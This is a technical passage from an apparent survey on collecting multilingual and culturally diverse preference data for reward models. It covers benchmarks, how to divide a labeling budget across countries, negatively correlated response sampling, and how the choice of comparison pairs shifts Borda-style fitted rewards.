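In *M-REWARDBENCH*, the first broad test of reward models across languages, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages and measured how often models picked the response that counted as better in English. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for language models acting as judges, and by an average of more than 8%, and up to 13%, for models that output a score and models trained by DPO. One DPO model with 13 billion parameters was right 73.6% of the time in German and 57.5% in Persian, compared with 50% for random guessing.

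That gap has since narrowed. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Their best model scored 89.2% on the 23 translated sets and 90.8% on the English original. It scored only 74.1% on IndoPref, a separate benchmark of Indonesian preferences, though that benchmark may be harder.

A good score on translated comparisons shows that a model ranks responses the same way in other languages as in English, but not that speakers of those languages would agree with the rankings. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts with English-specific concepts that don't translate well and carried the correct answers over from English. If Persian speakers preferred the response marked wrong, a reward model that had learned this would lose points.

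The training data for MR3 has a related limitation. Anugraha and colleagues kept an example only if a larger model's verdict matched the label in all three settings, which varied whether the instructions and reasoning were in English or the example's own language. This filter removes many bad labels, but also sound ones that the larger model can't predict, which could include the preferences that distinguish one community from another.

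*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a test that measures cultural knowledge more directly. Its 8,576 prompts cover ten cultures, and each prompt has one suitable response and three unsuitable ones. The best model chose the suitable response 76.5% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German, with English near the bottom at 71.5%. The questions differ between cultures, so this order may reflect how hard the questions are.

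The differences between subjects are more informative. Reward models did consistently well on safety, but values were the hardest subject and had the most variation in scores between cultures. GPT-4o translated the value questions from the English version of the World Values Survey, and language models wrote the suitable responses using reference material about each culture. So even this test measures agreement with a summary of a culture more than with people's choices.

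Still, CARB predicts how a trained model will behave better than the translated benchmark, M-RewardBench, does. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models and measured how well the trained models handled cultural questions. CARB accuracy accounted for over 60% of the variation in their performance, and M-RewardBench accuracy for less than 10%. Seeing almost no gap on translated comparisons therefore isn't enough reason for a developer to stop buying labels outside English.

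The newest multilingual benchmark, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), provides little human data to check against, with 1,242 comparisons in English and between 86 and 200 in each other language. Its annotators' safety preferences vary by language when ties are excluded, but 94.6% of the safety judgements are ties. At that rate, a language with 86 comparisons has about five untied safety judgements, far too few to establish a difference in values.

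### Why a language looks uncertain

A reward model might predict close to 50–50 on most comparisons in Yoruba because it has too few labels, because its language model represents Yoruba poorly, or because people really disagree about values. Selection rules respond to these causes differently, and collecting more labels is enough to address only the first.

If a language has few labels, BALD and D-optimal design choose comparisons in it until enough labels arrive, as they should. Poor representation in the underlying language model is harder to fix. The reward model computes scores from that model's features, and two Yoruba responses that a speaker would find very different may have almost the same features. The feature difference $z$ is then close to zero, so the prediction is near 50% and an entropy rule keeps wasting money on these comparisons. D-optimal design neglects the language instead,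 because it relies on $z^{\top}\mathcal I^{-1}z$, which is also near zero, and so skips these comparisons.

The experiments with CARE suggest that the underlying model affects how much ratings help, but they don't isolate the reason. Guo and colleagues trained several models on the same ratings and scored their answers out of 10. On Chinese questions, Gemma2-9B improved from 6.49 to 6.89, while Mistral-7B rose only from 3.53 to 3.61. The researchers conclude that models that start stronger benefit more. But another model in the same comparison rose from 3.78 to 4.88, so a low starting score doesn't reliably show that labels will be wasted.

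Poor representation can also make a model confidently wrong. Zhang and colleagues changed either the cultural content of responses or only their wording, language or explicit mention of the culture. The weaker reward models were more sensitive to the superficial changes. A model that relies on such cues may make confident predictions in a language it handles badly, and a rule that selects data by uncertainty would then pass over that language.

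Yoruba speakers may disagree about values among themselves, or they may agree with each other and disagree with speakers of other languages. In the first case, an entropy rule keeps requesting labels and BALD stops. In the second, if the model can learn a separate preference for Yoruba prompts, the problem is again too few labels. If it instead applies one preference to Yoruba and another language, labels from the two groups push its prediction in opposite directions. With equal numbers of labels and opposite nine-to-one majorities, the prediction settles at 50% and BALD stops, despite the strong agreement within each language.

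| Cause of the 50–50 prediction | Entropy rule | BALD or D-optimal design | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | Buys labels | Buys labels | More labels |
| Features barely distinguish the responses | Keeps buying | Skips the language | A better underlying model |
| Speakers disagree with each other | Keeps buying | Stops | A decision about how to represent the split |
| Languages disagree but share one reward | Keeps buying | Stops | A reward that depends on the language or country |

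A developer can usually separate these causes by having several speakers label the same random batch. If they often disagree, the language community is divided (or the annotators are careless). If they agree and the model's predictions on new comparisons improve after training on the batch, labels were scarce. If they agree but the predictions don't improve, the problem is either the features or a conflict with another language. Refitting the model on only the language being tested will help if the problem is a conflict, but not if it is the features.

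### Learning curves, costs and transfer

A rule for dividing the budget should take account of what each label achieves and what it costs. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, give a framework for this. Let $n_k$ be the number of labels from group $k$ and $c_k$ the cost of each one. The learning curve $M_k(\mathbf n)$ is the model's expected performance for group $k$ given all the labels, including those from other groups. With a budget $B$ and a weight $a_k$ on each group's performance, the developer solves

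$$\max_{\mathbf n}\; \sum_k a_k M_k(\mathbf n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k \le B.$$

Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000. A label costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Performance is

$$M_k(\mathbf n) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \gamma_{kj} n_j},$$

where $\gamma_{kj}$ is the value to country $k$ of a label from country $j$. A label from another country is worth 0.3. A country's own label is worth 1, except in country 2, where it is worth only 0.5.

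Equal sampling collects 200 labels from each country. Country 1 then has the equivalent of $200 + 0.3 \times 600 = 380$ labels, so its performance is $\sqrt{380}$, or 19.5. Country 2 has the equivalent of $100 + 180 = 280$ labels, so its performance is 16.7.

| Strategy | Labels from countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Performance in countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
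| In proportion to land area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Highest weighted average, with 1.5 times the weight on country 4 | 143, 0, 0, 857 | 20.0, 17.3, 17.3, 30.0 | 21.2 |

Average performance is highest when no labels are bought in countries 2 and 3, where they are less informative or more expensive. Country 2 still does better than under equal sampling, because 1,000 foreign labels worth 0.3 each help it more than the mixture equal sampling provides, but country 3 does worse. Repeatedly sampling the worst-served group would equalize performance, but would spend almost half the budget in country 2, where labels improve the model least.

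The framework also gives outsiders a way to audit a dataset. An auditor chooses their own objective $\tilde U$, finds the highest value the budget could have achieved, and subtracts the value of the developer's allocation:

$$\text{audit gap} = \max_{\mathbf n} \tilde U(\mathbf n) - \tilde U(\mathbf n_{\text{developer}}).$$

The size of the gap depends on the auditor's objective. An auditor who cares about the average would find a gap of 2.6 in the equally sampled dataset. One who cares only about the worst-served country would find a gap of 1.5 in the dataset with the highest average, because the lowest performance could have been 18.8 instead of 17.3. A large gap may therefore reflect a difference in aims rather than a mistake. Auditors also need the learning curves and the number of labels from each group, which developers rarely publish.

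Developers don't know the learning curves in advance either, so Cai and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that spends a small sum at each step on the group where it should raise the objective most. The algorithm needs only the current slope of each curve, which they estimate from how performance changed over the last few batches. They prove that it finds the best allocation if extra labels always help, with diminishing returns, and if the value of a label from one group doesn't depend on how many labels the other groups have supplied. It also came close to the best allocation in simulations that broke the last condition, but they drew every $\gamma_{kj}$ from between 0 and 1, so a label from one group never harmed another group.

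### When labels from one country hurt another

For satellite images, collecting no labels from country 2 is at worst inefficient, because people there lose nothing if others do the labeling and the map is accurate. Preference labels from country 4, however, may not help predict choices in country 2, or may make the predictions worse.

Suppose that norms in countries 2 and 4 conflict, so that a label from either one is worth −0.2 to the other instead of 0.3. With 500 labels each from countries 1 and 4, performance in country 2 becomes

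$$M_2 = \sqrt{0.3 \times 500 - 0.2 \times 500} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.1,$$

compared with 17.3 before. Equal sampling would give it 13.4. The allocation that slightly helped country 2 in the original example now costs it almost half its performance.

With the new numbers, the highest average is 20.9, which comes from buying all 1,000 labels in country 1 and none in country 2. Performance is then 31.6 in country 1 and 17.3 in every other country. Maximizing the average resolves a conflict between two countries without collecting labels from either. The calculation is correct, but few people would accept it as a way to decide whose values a model should learn.

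The result also depends on transfer terms, which the developer can't check without labels from country 2. The developer needs those labels to measure $M_2$ and to notice if labels from country 4 are lowering it. This is the best argument for a minimum quota, and it holds even for a developer who only wants a high average.

It is unclear how often transfer between countries is negative. It was positive in CARE, where adding examples about foreign cultures raised average scores on local culture from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. But many of CARE's questions concern facts, customs and proverbs, and knowledge of one culture's need not conflict with knowledge of another's. Opinions about religious observance or the role of women seem more likely to conflict.

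Training may also blur differences that are present in the data. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries, so labels from one couldn't interfere with another. Each model moved closer to its country's profile in an independent survey of cultural values, reducing the error by between 15.7% and 27.7%. But the models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, instead of using DPO, raised this to 30%. Even a balanced dataset can produce models that resemble one another much more than the countries do.

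### What a language label leaves out

Translated prompts are useful for comparing annotators. If Japanese and Brazilian annotators judge the same item, a difference in their choices can't come from the topic, though it can come from the translation. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models score higher when the translation is better, so part of any measured language gap may reflect translation quality. A more basic weakness for training is that translated prompts reproduce the concerns of whoever wrote the originals. Guo and colleagues searched four English-language collections of cultural knowledge and found only 50 to 61 usable questions per culture.

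In the same study, models also answered questions about a culture better in its own language than in English, although the gap was smaller for everyday common sense. PLURAL puts everything in English so that differences in language don't obscure differences in values. That makes sense for an experiment, but it gives a model no examples of how a Brazilian user would raise the issue in Portuguese.

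Many projects also treat a language as if it represented one culture. CARB pairs each of its ten cultures with one language, and CARE's main Arabic ratings come from two people. But Spanish, Arabic and English are each spoken in many countries whose norms differ, and a country such as India has many languages. If 80% of Spanish labels come from Mexico and 20% from Spain, the reward model will learn a mixture of the two countries' preferences for Spanish prompts, just as it did for groups A and B. Negative transfer may be worst here, because the prompt often doesn't indicate which country it comes from.

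Recording the country helps, but it can encourage stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model that defaults to a country's typical views risks stereotyping its users, while one that ignores national tendencies can flatten real cultural differences. They also leave respondents' views unchanged, including the view that men have more right to a job than women. Buying more labels from a country doesn't settle whether the model should act on such a preference.

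### A quota with adaptive selection inside it

A practical compromise is to guarantee each community a minimum number of labels and let the selection rule choose within that minimum. The steps would be:

1. List the combinations of country and language in the target population, treating Mexico and Spain as separate entries, and decide how much weight each should have.
2. Reserve a minimum number of labels for each entry. Draw half of these comparisons at random from prompts that people there wrote, have residents label them, and keep them out of training.
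3. Choose the other half with BALD or D-optimal design, ranking each comparison only against others from the same entry.
4. Spend the rest of the budget in batches. Each batch goes where it should bring the largest weighted gain per dollar, as in the greedy algorithm, but the developer checks every entry's reserved labels afterwards in case a gain for one has harmed another.
5. Reweight the labels when fitting the model, as in the example with groups A and B, so that the quota doesn't set each community's influence.

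A minimum of 400 labels would leave 200 for measurement, enough to estimate an accuracy of about 75% to within 6 points either way. In HelpSteer3, only Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian fall below 400. Raising all four to the minimum would take about 870 more comparisons, or 11% of the multilingual part. Covering several countries per language would take more. A developer with only 1,000 labels could meet this minimum for just two languages or countries, and would do better to limit what it promises than to spread 14 labels over each of 72 languages.

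In the four-country example, a minimum of 100 labels per country lowers the highest possible average from 21.4 to 20.2. It raises country 3's performance from 17.3 to 18.4 but lowers country 2's from 17.3 to 17.0, because the budget buys fewer labels in total. The minimum is much more useful if countries 2 and 4 conflict, raising country 2's performance from 7.1 to 10.7 when the rest of the budget is split between countries 1 and 4. It therefore lowers average performance modestly when transfer is positive but has a larger benefit when it isn't.

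Quotas are hardest to meet where annotators are scarce. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to evaluate their models, but the recruitment site Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Allocating the budget only by gain per dollar would drop such countries first, even though existing data probably covers them least well.

Governments can pay for a quota themselves. French made up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier arena dataset. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government arena that has collected several hundred thousand French prompts and interactions, with plans to expand to other countries, starting with Denmark. This greatly increases the amount of French data, but visitors choose whether to take part, so the quota doesn't determine which French speakers the data represents.

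## Selecting the responses to be compared

Annotators can express only the preferences that the offered responses allow, even if a quota brings more countries and languages into the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If a model writes only secular replies, a religious annotator can show which of those they prefer, but not that a religious reply would have been better. The feature difference $z$ is then zero along the religious dimension in every comparison, so no number of labels can provide Fisher information about how much that dimension matters to anyone.

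### What people prefer and what models write

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave people and language models the same 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. For each prompt they prepared three responses, one balanced and one leaning towards each end of a value dimension. In 70% of these sets, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

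The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and picked a favourite from the three prepared responses and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of these scores. In all five countries the scores peaked near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

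The 21 models answered the prompts freely, 20 times each, and a judge built on GPT-4o placed every answer relative to the balanced response. On the prepared responses, this judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores landed in the secular-rational, self-expression quadrant. Zhang and colleagues count a person as matched if each of their two scores is at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension, and the models matched only 41% of people. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with survival, than every model.

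The 41% may understate the overlap. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, a person's score on each is based on about seven choices and a model's on about 21 prompts, so people's scores vary more by chance. The main analysis also excluded every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, and people who liked that answer presumably had tastes closer to the models'. But neither problem explains why people's scores centre on the balanced responses while the models' scores all fall to one side.

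The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range of values a model expressed.

### Generating responses that differ

Developers usually draw the candidate responses to a prompt independently, from one model or several. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If a single response is traditional with probability $p$, a set of four contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^4$, so 15% corresponds to a $p$ of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is too many for an annotator to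 read.

Negatively correlated sampling generates the candidates together, so that including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%. The models evidently could write such responses but seldom did by default.

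An experiment tested whether the difference matters for learning. It used the opening prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge chose the response that fitted the value better. The researchers then tried four ways of steering two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each value: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, training it to imitate the chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO.

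The fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about as often as expected by chance when the responses were drawn independently, even from 21 different models. They won about 70% to 90% of the time when the responses were negatively correlated and came from one model. They improved even on secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, presumably because a model doesn't learn what makes an answer secular from four similar secular answers.

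The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. The comparison of the three response sets is fair because the judge's errors affect all of them, but the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting models. Each run also trained on only one value. A reward model trained on the choices of people who disagree would still have to combine those choices into one score.

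Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, the annotator chose among four responses: three negatively correlated ones and one default Llama response. Some opening prompts were fixed in advance, and annotators wrote the others and all the later prompts. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% of all comparisons include the annotator's explanation of their choice. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

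At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so the data can show disagreement about the same responses, which PRISM cannot. Ten answers can show that a prompt divides people but can't measure the split precisely, because the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 31 points either way.

One objection is that the researchers chose the value dimensions in advance. They concede that two dimensions don't cover all human values, but reply that a preference dataset should at least allow a model to learn the broadest known ones. That defends the negative result well, because if independent sampling fails on religion and security, it is unlikely to do well on subtler differences. It is a weaker defence of the positive result, because better coverage of these two dimensions doesn't establish better coverage of others, such as attitudes to hierarchy or humour. The candidates also depend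 on how the model interprets "diverse values". If its traditional answers are caricatures, a religious annotator may choose the secular answer because it is better written, and the reward model will learn that religious people prefer secular answers.

### Why the mix matters even with unlimited labels

Negatively correlated sampling includes unusual responses more often than the model would write them by default, which also changes what every other response is compared against. If all annotators shared one reward function and followed the Bradley-Terry model, this wouldn't affect the final ranking, because enough labels on any connected set of pairs would recover the same rewards. But when annotators have different reward functions, the ranking can depend on the mix of responses, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

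The fitted reward orders responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues prove this for the ideal case of one prompt, unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score.

1. The developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that would choose $y$ over $z$. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then minimizes
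$$-\,\mathbb E_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which gives
$$\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$
3. The left side is the Borda count of $y$. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and rises as $r(y)$ rises, so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward.

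The distribution $D$ appears on both sides, and an example from Shirali and colleagues shows how much it can matter. Half the population is of type A, with rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses. The other half is of type B, with rewards of 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 is best on average. The Bradley-Terry model gives these chances of choosing the first response in each pair:

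| Pair | Type A | Type B | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | σ(5) = 99.33% | σ(−6) = 0.25% | 49.79% |
| 1 against 3 | σ(2) = 88.08% | σ(−1) = 26.89% | 57.49% |
| 2 against 3 | σ(−3) = 4.74% | σ(5) = 99.33% | 52.04% |

Let response 3 make up a share $d$ of the draws, with responses 1 and 2 equally common, and count a response drawn against itself as a tie. The Borda counts are

$$\begin{aligned}
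B_1 &= \tfrac{1-d}{2}(0.5+0.4979)+0.5749\,d,\\
B_2 &= \tfrac{1-d}{2}(0.5021+0.5)+0.5204\,d.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting gives $B_1-B_2=-0.0021(1-d)+0.0545\,d$, which is zero when $d = 0.0021/0.0566$, or about 3.7%. Response 2 therefore has the higher fitted reward when response 3 makes up 2% of the draws, but response 1 has it when response 3 makes up 4%. This reversal happens even though people's preferences are the same in both cases, and it would happen even with infinite data.

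This happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Type B prefers response 2 to response 1 by six points and type A prefers response 1 by five, but both types choose their favourite more than 99% of the time, so type B's stronger preference hardly affects the data. Comparisons with response 3 then decide the order. Type A usually chooses response 3 over response 2, while type B only slightly prefers response 3 to response 1.

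The reversal is small in the fitted reward. Response 1 leads response 2 by about 0.07 when all three responses are equally common, and by 0.22 when nearly every comparison is against response 3. But training can magnify a small lead. With a KL penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, a lead of 0.22 multiplies the odds of writing response 1 instead of response 2 by about nine.

Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average reward (1, compared with 1.33 for the others), but it gets the highest fitted reward because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival. This is a mistake if the developer wants the highest average reward, but may be acceptable if the developer wants an answer few people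 reject.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses and estimating each group's rewards from its members' answers. Changing how often each option was drawn as a rival could alter the Borda order in 306 questions and the top option in 136. In half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the draws from some options to others was enough to change the order. Survey questions are probably more divisive than most prompts, so these rates may not apply to ordinary preference data.

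Real reward models are also less flexible than the proof assumes, because the same parameters score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a model that computes reward as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. This happens because the fit gives priority to the kinds of difference that dominate the other comparisons. The mix of comparisons can therefore affect how the model ranks even the pairs that annotators agree on.

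### Near-duplicate responses

The mix may change without anyone deciding to change it. Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, and each paraphrase adds to that answer's share of the draws. Suppose a pool of 40 responses contains one version of response 3 from the example above and 39 versions of responses 1 and 2. Response 3 makes up 2.5% of the pool, so response 2 is ahead. Adding one paraphrase of response 3 raises its share to 4.9%, which puts response 1 ahead.

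Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a requirement that would rule this out. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if a near-copy of a response gets almost the same reward as the original, and adding the near-copy hardly changes the reward of any other response. They prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense, but that a version which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours is. In a small experiment where language models wrote and judged answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

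If a pool contains only two distinct answers, paraphrases don't affect the fitted reward gap between them, because one reward difference can match one choice probability exactly. With a third answer, paraphrases can affect the fit. So when a developer uses negatively correlated sampling to add religious and balanced replies to a pool of secular ones, the religious preference becomes learnable, but the result also depends on how many versions of each reply the pool contains.

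### How much the fitted reward can lose

If the goal is the highest average utility, a method's shortfall can be measured by its distortion, which is the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst-case distortion over all populations. In its model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and they choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. Choices follow utilities more closely when $\beta$ is larger. Someone who picks their least favourite response (utility 0) over their favourite (utility 1) 1% of the time has a $\beta$ of $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

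Some loss is unavoidable when each person supplies only one comparison. Imagine that a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a little utility from every other response. The group sizes can be chosen so that every pair splits 50–50. No method can then tell which response the minority cares about, although its average utility is higher than that of the others by a factor approaching

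$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This factor is 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6. For a fitted reward with no KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most the square of this factor. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the limit to twice the factor. This is a large improvement when choices are consistent, from 25 to 10 when $\beta$ is 10. The paper's proof assumes that every response is equally common. It should extend to independent draws with unequal probabilities, because a response drawn twice as often can count as two identical candidates and the limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

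These fairly reassuring limits no longer hold once a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting version. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$, and a numerical version of their construction shows why. For 95% of people, response $c$ has a utility of 1, $a$ has 0.22 and $b$ has 0. The other 5% get a utility of 1 from $b$ and 0 from the others. Response $c$ makes up 98% of the draws, so nearly all comparisons involving $a$ or $b$ are against $c$.

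With $\beta$ at 4.6, $b$ beats $c$ 5.9% of the time, mostly because of the few people who like $b$ very much, and $a$ beats $c$ 5.1% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore higher for $b$ than for $a$, although $a$ has about four times the average utility and about 70% of people would choose it over $b$. This does no harm if the trained model can write $c$. But if the starting model almost never writes $c$, the penalty keeps it rare, and training moves the model from $a$ towards $b$. The problem arises when responses are compared mainly with others that the trained model will seldom produce. This is another reason to draw responses from the model being trained, and a reason to be cautious about sampling methods that add many responses it would rarely write.

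Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not fitting a reward. It looks for the policy whose responses have the best worst-case win rate against those of other policies within the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable factor, whatever the mix of comparisons. But it needs a good estimate of how people choose in each pair, so a selection rule that neglects some pairs can lead to the wrong policy when labels are limited. According to Halpern and colleagues, the voting rule behind it also ignores exact copies of a response, but adding a near-copy can change its result.

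### When an algorithm picks the pairs

The proof that fitted rewards follow Borda count needs the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently, so that every response faces the same mix of rivals. Adaptive rules break this condition on purpose. If $\nu(z \mid y)$ is the chance that the rival of $y$ is $z$, the fitted reward satisfies

$$\sum_z \nu(z\mid y)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z \nu(z\mid y)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)).$$

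The reward model still has to match each response's average win rate, but each response's rate is now measured against its own set of rivals. Two responses' win rates are therefore no longer comparable, just as two tennis players' records aren't if one of them has played only beginners.

Gölz and colleagues prove that a fitted reward can have unlimited distortion at any value of $\beta$ when pairs are drawn in a correlated way from a fixed distribution. The proof constructs bad cases, so it doesn't show that any particular selection rule chooses bad pairs. Under adaptive rules, the distribution also changes as labels arrive. Gölz and colleagues raise this issue for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same model to visitors' votes and shows new and highly ranked language models more often. They leave open whether adaptive sampling adds to the distortion. The claims below about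 adaptive rules are therefore inferred from the results for fixed mixes.

To give an idea of what to expect, the table shows the fitted rewards of Shirali and colleagues' three responses under three fixed mixes of comparison pairs, assuming unlimited labels.

| Mix of pairs | 1 against 2 | 1 against 3 | 2 against 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 33% | 33% | 33% | Response 1 leads by 0.07 |
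| Mostly the closest pair | 90% | 5% | 5% | Response 2 leads by 0.002 |
| Mostly the most lopsided pair | 5% | 90% | 5% | Response 1 leads by 0.10 |

Selecting near-ties would move the result towards the second row, since people split almost evenly between responses 1 and 2. In this example, that identifies the response with the higher average reward, but only because response 2 wins the direct comparison by a fraction of a point. Selecting pairs with large differences would move the result towards the third row. The choice of rule therefore affects which pairs the reward model fits well and which it fits poorly, and a developer who chooses a rule for its efficiency makes that decision without realising it.

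The most detailed comparison of such rules is ActiveUltraFeedback, in which Melikidze and colleagues applied nine of them to the same prompts. Three come from research on dueling bandits, algorithms that repeatedly choose two options to compare, usually to find the best one without wasting many comparisons on poor ones. Two are new and are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1, for a language model trained by DPO (averaged over four benchmarks) and for a reward model tested on RewardBench 2.

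| Rule | Pair it selects | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after a judge has scored them | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always a large and a small Qwen model's responses | 0.137 | 0.100 |
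| InfoMax (bandit) | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (bandit) | Two responses that could each plausibly be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | A reliably strong response and its most dangerous rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS (new) | One plausibly best and one plausibly worst response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | The pair in which one response could win most clearly | 0.120 | 0.339 |

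All three bandit rules did worse than random selection for the language model, and two of them did worse for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find good responses but often compare two strong ones, which gives a weak training signal. The new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, pair a strong response with a much weaker one. Their advantage for reward models is uncertain, because their average gains over five repeat runs were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection achieved in the main comparison. Their advantage for language models held up better, with average gains of 0.114 and 0.101, but it depends on the training method. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did remarkably well with two alternatives to DPO when there was plenty of data.

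A single language model supplied all the labels by scoring each response on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, so the experiment can't show how the rules behave when people disagree. Two responses that get similar scores from one judge are probably about equally good, but when many people judge, the scores may be similar because different groups strongly prefer different responses, such as a religious and a secular reply.

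In the running example, the mixed pool gives the first response in the contested pair a fitted lead of 1.05. A pair in which one response is simply better, and 95% of both groups choose it, has a lead of 2.94. Given these two pairs, a rule that favors large gaps selects the second, whose labels provide more information about quality, on which the groups agree, while a near-tie rule selects the contested pair, whose labels provide more information about the disagreement, or at least about the majority's side of it. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of labels, the contested pair's fitted lead would be zero, and the large-gap rule would be even less likely to select it.

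So the selection rules that did best in ActiveUltraFeedback may be the least likely to produce comparisons about contested values. This could suit a developer that wants annotators to judge only quality and plans to settle contested questions some other way. It is a poor fit for a developer that recruited a representative panel to learn where people differ, because the panel would spend most of its time on comparisons in which one answer is clearly bad.

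Selection rules also can only choose from the responses that were generated. If none of ActiveUltraFeedback's 30 replies to a grieving user mentions faith, all nine rules will pick two secular replies. The replies come from 30 models, each told to emphasize helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, which varies the quality and style of the responses but not obviously their values. Zhang and colleagues' result with 21 models suggests that adding more models would not make the values much more varied.

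## Selecting annotators and screening their answers

An algorithm can also choose who answers each comparison. The usual methods rate annotators by how reliable their answers appear, then ask the people whose answers should be most informative. Developers do much the same by hand when they test applicants or discard labels that look wrong. Both practices can exclude people who disagree with the majority, because an unusual choice can only count as a mistake when the reward model has one reward for everyone.

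### Rating annotators by rationality

Annotators differ in knowledge, attention and price. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, capture the first two differences by adding a rationality parameter $\beta_j$ for each annotator $j$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

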